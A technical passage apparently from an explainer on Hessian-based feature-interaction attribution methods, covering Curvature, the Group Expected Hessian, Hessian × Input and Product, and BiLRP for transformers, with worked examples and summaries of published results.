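Curvature depends on the units of the features. Suppose a model computes a room's floor area from its length and width in metres. The mixed derivative is 1, and so is Curvature. If we enter the length in centimetres and the model divides it by 100, the output is the same for every room, but the mixed derivative falls to 0.01 and Curvature to 0.0001. In general, multiplying a feature's values by c divides H_ij by c and Curvature by c². Switching one feature from kilometres to metres therefore divides the score of every pair it belongs to by a million, which can reorder a ranking. The mixed difference doesn't change, because it is calculated from the model's outputs, which stay the same.

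A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. H_ij then describes a rectangle whose sides are one standard deviation long. This removes the arbitrary unit, but the score now depends on the dataset. The same model can get a different score at the same input if someone standardises the features with data from another city or year.

Curvature can also be high when a feature is absent. For x1·x2 at (0, 3), the first feature equals its reference value, so the mixed difference is 0, but Curvature is 1, the same as at (2, 3). This matters most for sparse inputs. Suppose a model has one input for each of 10,000 words, and a review contains 50 different words. Curvature can give high scores to any of about 50 million pairs, but only 1,225 of them consist of two words in the review.

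In describing Hessian × Product, Eberle and colleagues count a pair of features as relevant when both are present in the data and the model reacts to them jointly. Curvature measures only the joint reaction. In their digit-matching test, it did no better than the Saliency rule, which checks only whether both features are present. Because curvature doesn't require the features to be present, it can be useful for a different purpose. For example, an editor who wants to know which word would change the effect of "bad" needs scores for words that are not yet in the sentence.

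### Logit or probability

The choice of output can decide whether there is an interaction at all. Suppose that a classifier's logit is additive, so that z = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + ... everywhere. The mixed derivative then depends on which output we differentiate, as follows, with every entry multiplied by w_i·w_j:

| Output | Logit −2 | Logit 0 | Logit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | +0.080 | 0 | −0.080 |
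| Loss, if the positive class is correct | +0.105 | +0.250 | +0.105 |

The second derivative of the probability has opposite signs at logits of −2 and 2 because the sigmoid curves upward below 0 and downward above 0. Features that appear to reinforce each other when the predicted probability is low therefore appear redundant when it is high, even though their weights are the same.

Whether this is a real interaction depends on the question. If two risk factors each add 2 to the logit of a disease, a person who starts at a logit of −4 has a risk of 1.8% with neither factor, 11.9% with either one alone and 50% with both. The mixed difference is 28 percentage points, and those extra cases are real for a hospital deciding how many beds it needs. For someone who starts at 0, the risks are 50%, 88.1% and 98.2%, and the mixed difference is −28 points.

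But neither number shows that the classifier learned anything about the combination of the two factors, because any model with an additive logit and a sigmoid would produce such numbers. To find out whether the network itself combines two features, we should use the logit. The probability is the right output when a decision depends on it, as long as the explanation names it as the output.

With more than two classes, the curvature of a single logit can also be misleading. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between them. If we add x1·x2 to every logit, all the probabilities stay the same, but H_12 rises by 1 for each logit. Computing H_12 for the difference between two classes' logits avoids this problem.

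### Averaging over the data: the Group Expected Hessian

Several of these failures come from looking at a single input. If we only want to know whether a smooth model contains an interaction anywhere, one input with a nonzero H_ij proves it does. Checking many inputs makes us much more likely to find one where the model isn't saturated. A scientist looking for genes that act together usually wants to know whether an interaction exists anywhere in the model.

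H_ij is almost never exactly zero in a trained network, even if the two features don't interact in the world, because noise in the training data leaves small fluctuations in the network's output. A method for scientific discovery has to separate these fluctuations from real effects. *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cui, Marttinen and Kaski, 2020) compares three ways to combine the Hessian entries from all inputs.

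One method takes the absolute value of H_ij at each input and then averages. Nothing can cancel, so it misses few interactions, but it also adds up all the ripples. The other method averages first and then takes the absolute value. Ripples of random sign cancel, but so does a real interaction that is positive in one part of the data and negative in another.

Their own method, the Group Expected Hessian (GEH), is a compromise. A clustering algorithm divides the inputs into M groups A_1, ..., A_M of similar inputs, and the score is

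GEH_ij = Σ_m (share of the data in A_m) · | average of H_ij over A_m |

Suppose the inputs fall into two equally large groups, and H_ij is +2 throughout the first and −2 throughout the second. Averaging the absolute values gives 2, averaging before taking the absolute value gives 0, and GEH gives 2. If H_ij is instead noise, equal to +0.5 for half the inputs in each group and −0.5 for the other half, averaging the absolute values gives 0.5 and the other two scores are 0. GEH gets both cases right because nearby inputs tend to share an interaction's sign but not the sign of the noise. With one group, GEH is the same as averaging first, and with one group per input, it is the same as averaging absolute values. Cui and colleagues increase M, the number of groups, until the ranking of the pairs stops changing much.

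The other half of the method is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Cui and colleagues approximate it with dropout, treating each run as a sample from the distribution with its own GEH score. They count a pair as interacting if its mean score is more than two standard deviations above zero. A separate linear regression models the features' individual effects, because these often dominate real data and a small network might otherwise learn nothing else.

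Cui and colleagues also prove that the error in GEH is at most proportional to the network's prediction error. No such guarantee is possible in general for the Hessian at a single point. For example, adding 0.01·sin(100·x1)·sin(100·x2) to a model changes its output by at most 0.01 but can change H_12 by 100. The average of H_ij over a rectangle is much more stable because, by the rectangle identity, it depends only on the outputs at the four corners. In this example, it can change by at most 0.04 divided by the rectangle's area.

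For their first test, they simulated data with eight features and seven interacting pairs, using formulas such as x1·x2, x5/x6 and max(x7, x8), and added varying amounts of noise. On average, GEH with 11 groups ranked the true pairs higher than methods based on the network's weights, on SHAP interaction values or on a linear model with product terms. It came close to a regression given the correct formulas. Averaging the signed mixed derivatives over all the data missed two pairs, including x2²·e^x3. The mixed derivative of that term is 2·x2·e^x3, and x2 was spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, so the positive and negative values cancelled. Averaging absolute values flagged every pair, including those that didn't interact.

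They then used three real datasets and shuffled the target values 500 times, which destroys any true relationship with the features. Every interaction that a method reports on shuffled data is false, and a well-calibrated method should report about 5%:

| Dataset | Average first | GEH | Average absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 1.5% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Bike sharing | 1.7% | 4.2% | 21.0% |
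| Energy efficiency | 1.3% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

GEH is close to the intended rate on two datasets and almost double it on the third. The last column shows 100% because its score is an average of absolute values, which can't be negative. Noise therefore always pushes the score above zero, and if the noise is similar in every sample of the network, the interval around the mean won't include zero. GEH has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

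On the original data, GEH detected an interaction between longitude and latitude for house prices, and between the hour and whether it is a working day for bike rentals. Averaging first missed the bike interaction. Working days have different peak hours from other days, so the effect of a working day probably rises and falls during the day.

When Cui and colleagues added an artificial interaction to each dataset, they used only one group so that they didn't have to choose M for every run. This version still matched or beat the other methods on the housing and bike data. It did worse than SHAP interaction values and the linear model on the energy data, which has about 600 examples, too few to train a good network.

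The method also worked on hidden neurons. In an image network trained to recognise a 7 on the left together with a 0 on the right, the strongest interaction in the layer examined was between a neuron for "7 on the left" and one for "0 on the right".

These are good results for a score based on plain second derivatives, but they depend on the quality of the network. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) doubts that current methods can train Bayesian networks accurately enough. Janizek and colleagues object that it is unclear how to apply the method to ordinary networks. The formula needs only a Hessian, so we could compute it for any smooth network, but we would lose the uncertainty estimate. Averaging also doesn't help with a ReLU network, or with a network saturated at every data point.

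### Feature-Function Curvature Analysis

A more recent global method goes back to averaging absolute values. Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, describe each feature with four numbers: the average size of its slope, the variance of its slope, the average size of its own second derivative, and an interaction score. The interaction score of feature i is

X_i = Σ over j ≠ i of the average of |H_ij|

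Before differentiating, they deal with two of the problems above by temporarily replacing each ReLU with a smooth function and rescaling the features, first to the same variance and then by rank to values between 0 and 1. The rank scale removes the units but also distorts the derivatives, making them larger where data are sparse, because a small step in rank there is a large step in the feature's value. For classifiers, they use the largest logit, which is additive when the network is additive but can include terms that all the classes share.

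Najafi and colleagues' most practical test used simulated loan data in which every effect was either curved or an interaction. A linear model on the raw features had an R² of only 0.009. They trained a small network on the same data and computed the four numbers for each feature. The risk of the loan's purpose and the number of recent credit inquiries had the highest interaction scores, 6.90 and 5.34, while the debt-to-income ratio had a strongly curved effect. When they added the product of the first two features and the square of the debt-to-income ratio to the linear model, its R² rose to 0.697.

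This shows that the scores can point to useful new features. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the interaction, because both terms were added at once. Summing over all partners also hides which features interact with each other. H_ij equals H_ji, so two features that interact only with each other would have the same score. These two score 6.90 and 5.34, so at least one of them has another partner in the network, which only the scores for individual pairs could identify.

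A second test used simulated loans whose outcome depended on the product of credit history length and recent inquiries. Credit history length had an interaction score of 2.45. In another network, trained on new data generated without the inquiries, the SHAP importance of credit history length dropped from 7.56 to 0.44, so almost all of it had come from the interaction.

In these simulations the interactions were strong, and the networks had plenty of signal to learn from. The results of Cui and colleagues suggest caution on noisier data, because X_i is a sum of the same averages that flagged every pair in the shuffled housing data. Najafi and colleagues don't offer a threshold that separates interactions from noise, but repeating the analysis on shuffled data would provide one.

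### The cost of a Hessian

Reverse-mode differentiation, the procedure used in training, finds all the slopes of one output with a small multiple of the computation needed for the output itself. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) explains that this multiple doesn't depend on the number of inputs. To get second derivatives, we can treat the slope along one feature as a new output and run another backward pass. This gives one column of the Hessian, which contains that feature's second derivatives with all the others. The full Hessian takes about one such pass per input.

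Each of these passes is a special case of a Hessian-vector product. For any list of numbers v, one per input, we can compute Hv without building H by taking the gradient of the weighted sum of slopes g_1·v_1 + g_2·v_2 + ... . If v is 1 for feature j and 0 elsewhere, Hv is column j of H. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces the technique to a 1994 paper by Pearlmutter.

Estimates of the computation needed for a Hessian-vector product vary with the method and the unit of comparison. *Rod Flow* (2026) puts it at about twice that of a gradient, while *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) allows for up to five times. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about 12 times that of evaluating the function itself.

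When a network has many inputs, one pass per input is still too many. Jumelet and Zuidema could not compute the full Hessian for RoBERTa, a language model, even though they limited their sentences to 14 words. With 768 numbers per word, a 14-word sentence has 10,752 inputs, and its Hessian has about 116 million entries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and its Hessian would have nearly 23 billion entries.

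Estimating only a total for each feature takes fewer passes. When v is a vector of random +1s and −1s, the square of the i-th number in Hv is, on average, the sum of H_ij² over all j. Averaging these squares over a modest number of random vectors therefore gives a rough estimate of each feature's total Curvature, including the term from its own second derivative, without computing any individual pair.

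For tables with hundreds of columns, using the Hessian takes much less time than testing each pair of features separately. Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network and found that those based on the Hessian scaled much better. With 500 features, they estimated that a sampled version of Shapley interactions would take 1,000 hours, because the number of forward passes grows with the number of pairs.

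For small problems, the Hessian no longer takes less compute than mixed differences. The mixed difference for one pair takes four evaluations of the model, while a single Hessian-vector product takes the equivalent of about 12. Computing the mixed differences for all pairs of d features, with the other features held at their reference values, takes one evaluation with every feature absent, d with one feature present and d(d − 1)/2 with two present. With 500 features, that is 125,251 evaluations, against the equivalent of about 6,000 for the Hessian. With 40 features it is 821 against about 480, and with 22 or fewer, the mixed differences take fewer evaluations than the Hessian.

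## Hessian times input: when the rule is exact and when it is not

Hessian × Input multiplies the Hessian entry for a pair of features by the two feature values:

score = x_i x_j H_ij

The multiplication fixes three problems with Curvature. First, the score no longer depends on the units of the inputs. In the floor-area example, a room of 4 by 3 metres gets 4 · 3 · 1 = 12. If we enter the length in centimetres, the Hessian entry falls to 0.01 but the length rises to 400, so the score is still 12. Second, the score is zero when either feature is absent, because one of the factors is then zero. Third, the score has a sign, since nothing is squared, and it has the same units as the output. At (2, 3) it is 6 for x1·x2 and −6 for −x1·x2.

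*Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, 2020) multiplies H_ij by only one of the two features. When each feature is a single number, the score is the square of x_i H_ij. The quantity x_i H_ij is the rate at which the Gradient × Input score of feature i changes with feature j. In the paper's example, a driving system is at a yield sign, and the question is how a passing car affects the importance of the sign. The result depends on which feature's importance is in question. For x1·x2 at (2, 3), x_i H_ij is 2 for the importance of x1 and 3 for that of x2. This difference can be informative, but the score still depends on the units of feature j, and it can be high when feature j is absent.

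### Zero as the reference input

Multiplying by x_i and x_j treats zero as the value that means "absent". The score therefore stays the same when a feature is rescaled, but can change when the feature is shifted. Suppose a model multiplies the temperature in degrees Celsius by the hours of sunshine. At 20 °C and 2 hours, the Hessian entry is 1 and the score is 40. If we switch to kelvin and have the model subtract 273.15 first, the predictions and the Hessian entry stay the same, but the score rises to 293.15 · 2 = 586.3.

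The mixed difference with a zero reference jumps in the same way, because "absent" now means absolute zero. The rule's calculation is therefore correct, but its choice of reference is implicit, whereas the mixed difference makes it explicit. To use another reference input r, we can replace the two feature values with x_i − r_i and x_j − r_j. Standardising the data has a similar effect, since subtracting the mean makes the average example the reference input.

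For images, zero usually means black, so a black pixel gets a score of zero no matter how much the model depends on it. The input values can also make a map of scores look convincing for the wrong reason. Taimeskhanov and Garreau mention that Gradient × Input tends to behave like an edge detector, and Hessian × Input multiplies by the input twice.

### Two Taylor expansions

The rule looks like a term from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. For two features, an expansion at zero gives

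f(x) = f(0) + x_1 g_1(0) + x_2 g_2(0) + ½ x_1² H_11(0) + ½ x_2² H_22(0) + x_1 x_2 H_12(0) + ...

The last term shown is the interaction, and it uses the Hessian at zero. But Hessian × Input uses the Hessian at x. If we expand at x instead, use the expansion to predict f(0) and rearrange, we get

f(x) − f(0) = x_1 g_1(x) + x_2 g_2(x) − ½ x_1² H_11(x) − ½ x_2² H_22(x) − x_1 x_2 H_12(x) + ...

The second-order terms now have a minus sign because the slopes at x already count the interaction twice. For x_1 x_2 at (2, 3), the Gradient × Input scores are 6 and 6, which add up to 12. Subtracting the Hessian × Input score, x_1 x_2 H_12 = 6, gives the correct output of 6, while adding it gives 18.

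Hessian × Input combines the Hessian at x with the form of the expansion around zero. Gradient × Input mixes the two expansions in the same way. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) presents Gradient × Input as a first-order Taylor term relative to zero, although the formula uses the gradient at x. This doesn't change the sign of the score, because the first-order term has a plus sign whether f(x) − f(0) is expanded around zero or around x. The second-order term has a plus sign in the expansion around zero but a minus sign in the expansion around x, so mixing them gives Hessian × Input the wrong sign.

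If we only want the mixed difference, though, the plus sign is right. Of its four outputs, only f(0, 0) differs from f(x) in both features, so only its expansion at x contains x_1 x_2 H_12(x). That output enters the mixed difference with a plus sign, and the slopes cancel:

mixed difference = x_1 x_2 H_12(x) + terms with third and higher derivatives

The remaining terms account for changes in H_12 between x and zero. The rectangle identity gives the same result without a series. The mixed difference is x_i x_j times the average of H_ij over the rectangle, and Hessian × Input replaces that average with the value of H_ij at the corner x. If both features are nonzero, the rule is correct exactly when the two are equal. If H_ij stays within δ of its value at x throughout the rectangle, the error is at most δ times the rectangle's area.

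The rule is guaranteed to be exact when H_ij is constant. The model is then the sum of a multiple of x_i·x_j, a part without x_i and a part without x_j. The simplest case is the product x1·x2. At (2, 3) the rule gives 2 · 3 · 1 = 6, which matches the mixed difference.

For x_1^a · x_2^b with positive exponents, the mixed difference from zero is the whole output, but Hessian × Input gives a·b times the output, so the error depends on the exponents. For x_1^2 · x_2 at (2, 3), Hessian × Input gives 24 instead of 12. It gives nine times the correct value for the product of two cubes and a quarter of the correct value for the product of two square roots.

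### Three functions for which the rule fails

The table compares the rule with the mixed difference for the product and three other functions. The length function is sqrt(x1² + x2²), the distance from the origin. The full-matrix column sums x_i x_j H_ij over all i and j, so it counts each pair twice and includes each feature's own second derivative.

| | Output | Mixed difference for x1 and x2 | Hessian × Input for x1 and x2 | Sum of the full matrix |
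|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 at (2, 3) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Capped sum at (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Length at (3, 4) | 5 | −2 | −1.152 | 0 |
| x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 if x3 stays at 1, 0 if it is absent | 1 | 6 |

The capped sum is flat at (1, 1), so multiplying its Hessian by the inputs still gives zero. In a smooth model that levels off, the multiplication helps a little. For 1 − e^−(x1 + x2), the rule gives −0.008 at (0.1, 0.1), where the mixed difference is −0.009. At (1, 1) it gives −0.135 instead of −0.400, and at (3, 3) it gives −0.022 instead of −0.903. Curvature alone ranks these three inputs in reverse order of interaction strength. Hessian × Input correctly ranks (0.1, 0.1) last, but it still ranks (1, 1) far above (3, 3), where the interaction is strongest.

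The rule still underestimates the size of the interaction by over 40% for the length function, which has no flat region. The function's mixed derivative is −x1·x2/(length)³, which is −0.096 at (3, 4) but −0.96 at (0.3, 0.4). The value at the corner (3, 4) is smaller in magnitude than the average over the rectangle, which is −2/12, or about −0.167.

For the triple product, each pair's score is correct if the third feature stays present. The three pairs each score 1, so their scores sum to 3, but the output is only 1. The sum is too large because it counts the same joint effect three times.

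### What the scores add up to

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions explains the sums in the last column. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all the inputs by any positive number t multiplies the output by t^k. The product x1·x2 has degree 2 because doubling both inputs quadruples the output. The triple product has degree 3, and the length has degree 1.

To derive the theorem, hold x fixed and write the output as a function of t:

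f(t·x) = t^k · f(x)

Differentiating both sides once with respect to t and then setting t to 1 gives the sum of the Gradient × Input scores:

Σ_i x_i g_i = k · f(x)

Differentiating twice gives the sum of the Hessian × Input scores:

Σ_ij x_i x_j H_ij = k(k − 1) · f(x)

The entries of the full matrix therefore sum to 2 · 6 = 12 for the product, 3 · 2 · 1 = 6 for the triple product and 0 for the length. Counting each pair once and halving each feature's own term gives a total of k(k − 1)/2 times the output, which equals the output only for k = 2.

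Most models have no single degree. For x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the output is 3, and the three terms contribute 0, 2 and 6 to the sum of the full matrix. So the scores leave out linear effects, as they should, but give more weight to terms with more features. We can't read a score as a share of the output unless we know the model is quadratic.

### The exact case: dot products

The comparison models of Eberle and colleagues do have the right degree. Their output is the dot product of two lists of h numbers, φ(x) and φ(x'), which the same network φ computes from the two inputs:

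y(x, x') = φ_1(x)·φ_1(x') + ... + φ_h(x)·φ_h(x')

If φ is linear, y is a weighted sum of products x_i x'_j, and each term is the score for its pair. Real networks aren't linear, so Eberle and colleagues make the weaker assumption that φ is homogeneous of degree 1, meaning that φ(t·x) = t·φ(x) for every positive t. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property because multiplying the input by t multiplies every weighted sum in the network by t, and max(0, t·z) = t·max(0, z). Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several values, also scale their output by t. A bias is a constant added to a weighted sum, so it would not grow with t.

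Scaling the input also never changes which ReLUs are active, so the slopes of φ are the same at t·x as at x. Eberle and colleagues use this to expand y near zero. They choose the point (ε·x, ε·x') with a tiny ε, since a ReLU network has a kink at zero itself. The terms of the expansion then work out as follows:

1. The value of y at this point is ε²·y(x, x'), which is practically zero.
2. The slope of y along x_i is Σ_m (slope of φ_m along x_i) · φ_m(ε·x'). The last factor is practically zero, so the first-order terms vanish, and the same holds for x'_j.
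3. The second derivative within a single input is zero, because φ is linear around the point.
4. The mixed derivative along x_i and x'_j is Σ_m (slope of φ_m along x_i) · (slope of φ_m along x'_j). This doesn't vanish, and since the slopes are the same near zero as at the actual inputs, we can compute it there.

The result is Hessian × Product, x_i x'_j H_ij. For general models, using the Hessian at x in an expansion at zero is a mistake, but here the Hessians at x and at zero are equal. For the same reason, averaging the Hessian along the line from zero, as Integrated Hessians does, wouldn't change the scores.

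We can also write the rule with first derivatives only:

x_i x'_j H_ij = Σ_m (Gradient × Input score of x_i for φ_m) · (Gradient × Input score of x'_j for φ_m)

This shows why the scores sum to the similarity. When we sum over all i and j, each term becomes the total of the Gradient × Input scores for φ_m(x) times the total for φ_m(x'). By Euler's theorem with k = 1, these totals are φ_m(x) and φ_m(x'), so the sum is y(x, x'). This sum also agrees with the theorem for k = 2. As a function of both inputs together, y has degree 2, so its full Hessian × Input matrix sums to 2y. The blocks within x and within x' are zero, and the block that links x to x' appears twice, so each copy sums to y.

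The Hessian isn't zero, even though φ has no curvature inside each linear piece, because the dot product multiplies two outputs. The slope of y along x_i therefore contains φ_m(x') as a factor, and that factor changes with x'_j. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) builds the Hessian of a ReLU classifier's loss in a similar way, from the slopes of its logits and its predicted probabilities. The curvature in that case comes only from the loss function, whereas here it comes from the dot product, which is the comparison we want to explain. The rule can't show how two features of the same input work together. If φ detects the phrase "not bad", Hessian × Product can link "not" and "bad" to words in the other sentence, but it can't link them to each other.

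The factored form takes one backward pass per output for each of the two inputs. In the image network VGG-16, the layer that Eberle and colleagues examined has 8,192 outputs for images of 128 by 128 pixels, so it would need 16,384 passes. They added a random projection that compresses the outputs to 100 numbers, reducing this to 200 passes.

### An exact sum with poor parts

It is tempting to trust scores that add up to the output. But the sum only says that the errors cancel. For one feature from each input, we can work out the mixed difference of a dot product, and it has the same form as Hessian × Product:

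mixed difference = Σ_m (change in φ_m(x) from removing x_i) · (change in φ_m(x') from removing x'_j)

The only difference is that Hessian × Product estimates the effect of each removal with Gradient × Input, so its score for a pair is only as accurate as those estimates.

The function φ(a, b) = min(a, b) is large only if both features are large. Eberle and colleagues use it to detect adjacent digits in a network that compares historical astronomical tables. If both inputs are (2, 3), φ is 2 for each and the similarity is 4. The minimum has slope 1 along a and slope 0 along b, so Hessian × Product assigns all 4 points to the pair of a and a' and nothing to the other three pairs. But removing either feature brings the minimum down to 0, so the mixed difference is 4 for every pair. These four differences sum to 16, so no set of scores that sums to 4 could match them all. Still, giving b no role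 is a strange result for a function that requires both features.

In deep networks, noise is a bigger problem. Each layer multiplies the gradient by its weights and sets it to zero at inactive ReLUs, so a small change to the input can switch some ReLUs and change the gradient sharply while the output barely changes. Eberle and colleagues describe the gradient as becoming larger, more variable and less informative with every added layer. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also describes Gradient × Input as noisy for deep networks. A correct sum doesn't rule out noisy scores, since 1,000 and −999 add up to 1, as do 0.5 and 0.5. Hessian × Product multiplies two noisy scores, so their errors multiply too.

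### BiLRP and the parameter γ

BiLRP, the method that Eberle and colleagues developed to improve on Hessian × Product, is based on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides each neuron's share of the output among the neurons in the layer below. Let a_j be the activity of neuron j, w_jk its weight to neuron k in the layer above, and R_k the share that neuron k has received. The rule is

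R_j = Σ_k [a_j ρ(w_jk) / Σ_j a_j ρ(w_jk)] · R_k

where ρ(w) = w for negative weights and ρ(w) = (1 + γ)·w for positive ones. The parameter γ is zero or larger. Raising it gives more weight to positive contributions, which makes the negative ones smaller relative to the total. The fractions for each neuron k still add up to 1, so nothing gets lost.

BiLRP applies the same idea to pairs of neurons, one from each input's copy of the network. Each pair passes its score to pairs in the layer below, in proportion to a_j a_j' ρ(w_jk) ρ(w_j'k'). Storing a score for every pair would take far too much memory in a large network, but Eberle and colleagues prove that we can get the same result by running ordinary LRP for each of the h outputs on each input, then multiplying and adding the scores. Hessian × Product combines Gradient × Input scores in the same way.

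A single ReLU shows what γ does. Let φ = ReLU(x1 − x2), with x = (3, 1) and x' = (2, 1). The outputs are 2 and 1, so the similarity is 2. With γ = 0, the LRP scores for x are 3 and −1. With γ = 1, the positive contribution counts double, so the contributions are 6 and −1, and rescaling them to sum to 2 gives 2.4 and −0.4. The scores for pairs are:

| Pair | Mixed difference, other features present | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
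|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x1' | 2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| x1 and x2' | −2 | −3 | −0.8 |
| x2 and x1' | −1 | −2 | −0.53 |
| x2 and x2' | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Setting γ = 1 shrinks the large positive and negative scores that cancel at γ = 0, which brings the score for x1 and x1' much closer to the mixed difference. But it also shrinks real negative contributions. Here x2 does lower the output, and with γ = 1 its scores are too close to zero. In the digit-matching test of Eberle and colleagues, the correct explanation contains no negative scores, so a method that suppresses them has an advantage. In a task where some features count against a match, a large γ could hide their effect.

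We can also describe γ as a choice of reference input. Eberle and colleagues derive the rule from a Taylor expansion around the point where the neuron above just switches off, which they find by reducing the activities in the layer below. With γ = 0, all activities shrink at the same rate and the neuron switches off at zero. With γ = 1, activities with positive weights shrink twice as fast as the others. In the example, the ReLU then switches off at (0.6, 0.6), after x1 has fallen by 2.4 and x2 by 0.4. These two decreases equal the magnitudes of the LRP scores.

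The case γ = 0 is identical to Hessian × Product. To see this, write each share as the neuron's activity times a factor, R_j = a_j c_j. With γ = 0, the rule becomes

c_j = Σ_k w_jk · [a_k / Σ_j a_j w_jk] · c_k

The fraction in brackets is neuron k's output divided by its input. Without biases, it is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 otherwise, which is also the ReLU's slope, so the formula is the chain rule for gradients. At the input layer, c_i is the gradient and R_i is Gradient × Input. Multiplying these scores for x and x' and summing over the h outputs gives Hessian × Product. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves more generally that, for single features, LRP equals Gradient × Input with each activation function's slope replaced by the ratio of its output to its input.

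LRP can also reduce noise by adding a small constant ε to the denominator. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses a relatively large ε of 0.1 to weaken the influence of neurons whose weighted inputs nearly cancel. Unlike γ, ε loses part of the output as the scores are passed back through the network. For ReLU(x1 − x2) at (3, 1), the scores become 2.86 and −0.95, which add up to 1.9 instead of 2.

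Layer-by-layer rules can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) points this out for the ε rule, and it is also true for γ. If we rewrite x1 − x2 as 2·x1 − x1 − x2, with separate neurons for the two copies of x1, the scores at (3, 1) with γ = 1 change from 2.4 and −0.4 to 2.25 and −0.25. With γ = 0 they stay at 3 and −1, because a gradient depends only on the function. So γ makes the scores more stable, but it also makes them depend on how the network is built as well as what it computes.

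Eberle and colleagues found that a small nonzero γ worked best for digit matching, and they used 0.09. For VGG-16, they used 0.5 in the layers near the input and lowered it in steps to 0 in the last layers. The explanations were often surprising. For one pair of photographs with a large animal in each, the similarity came mainly from a small white calf on the right of the first.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, went further and tested whether changing the data had the effect that BiLRP suggested. They examined CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and two other image networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to match altered versions of the same image. BiLRP attributed the similarity between two photographs of garbage trucks to a text logo in the corner for CLIP, and to the trucks themselves for the other two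 networks. Kauffmann and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on each network's outputs to tell eight kinds of truck apart, and inserted a logo into every test image. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% with CLIP, but only from 74.8% to 74.5% with SimCLR, and stayed at 80.2% with Barlow Twins. When they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on the images with logos rose to 85.0%.

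This is good evidence that BiLRP found something real, because the explanation came from pairs of images and the confirmation from a separate measurement. We can't tell whether the simpler Hessian × Product rule would also have found the logo, because the study didn't run it on the same images.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, don't satisfy φ(t·x) = t·φ(x). Several of their parts break it:

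- Attention replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the text. It computes the weights from those same vectors, so doubling the vectors also changes the weights.
- Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the vector doubles both, so the output stays the same.
- GELU, a smooth replacement for ReLU, bends around zero instead of having a single kink there.
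- Bias terms don't grow with the input.

Layer normalisation has degree 0 if we ignore a tiny constant in its denominator, and by Euler's theorem the Gradient × Input scores of a degree-0 function add up to 0. If a network normalises its input before doing anything else, its Hessian × Product scores also add up to 0, however similar the two texts are. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) likewise names normalisation and the products inside attention as the parts of a transformer that need new LRP rules.

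Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapted BiLRP to transformers, mostly with rules from Ali et al. (2022). The adapted method changes only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. It treats the attention weights and the denominator in layer normalisation as constants, so attention becomes a fixed weighted average. For GELU, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. At an input of 1, for example, GELU's output is 0.84 but its slope is 1.08, so Gradient × Input would pass down more than the neuron produced.

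With these parts held constant, the network is linear in its input, apart from the biases. All other layers use the rule with γ = 0, so any improvement over Hessian × Product must come from holding these parts constant, not from damping negative contributions.

Vasileiou and Eberle first compared the total of the scores with the network's outputs on 300 samples from a standard set of sentence pairs. The total was unrelated to the outputs with plain gradients but rose in proportion to them with the new rules. The biases caused the remaining gap.

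They then trained a version of the language model BERT to count the nouns that two sentences have in common, so that the relevant pairs of words were known. They compared each method's scores with the correct pairs using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two patterns match perfectly. BiLRP reached 0.81 and Hessian × Product 0.62. Hessian × Product did worse than a simple rule that reached 0.67 working directly from the word vectors, without using what the network had learned to do with nouns. Its scores favoured nouns but included many negative values. The network counted imperfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.21 on the training data and 0.87 on the test data, so some of the disagreement may reflect what the network really computes.

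Another test used four models that had not been trained on this counting task. Vasileiou and Eberle added up each word's scores over all its partners, then started with an empty sentence and inserted the words in order of importance. After each step they measured how far the network's output was from its output for the full sentence. A good ranking gets close quickly, which gives a small area under the curve:

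| Model | Random order | Word vectors | Hessian × Product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| Multilingual BERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| SBERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

BiLRP was best for every model. Hessian × Product was no better than a random order for BERT and SBERT, and only slightly better for the other two. Transformers also break the assumption that makes this rule's scores add up to the similarity. But like the tests of Bley and colleagues, this experiment ranked single words, so it doesn't directly test the scores for pairs.

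Vasileiou and Eberle also used BiLRP to look for weaknesses in these models. When BERT's output was an average over all positions in a sentence, the markers that separate sentences contributed most to similarity, even though they appear in every input and carry no information about its meaning. SBERT, which was trained to compare sentences, relied on these markers much less.

The explanations take a lot of computation. BERT's output has 768 numbers, so each pair of sentences needs 1,536 backward passes, and Vasileiou and Eberle report about two minutes per pair on an older graphics card. The scores for one sentence can be reused in other comparisons. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that memory can also become a problem for long texts, because the method must store a score for every combination of input and output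 number.

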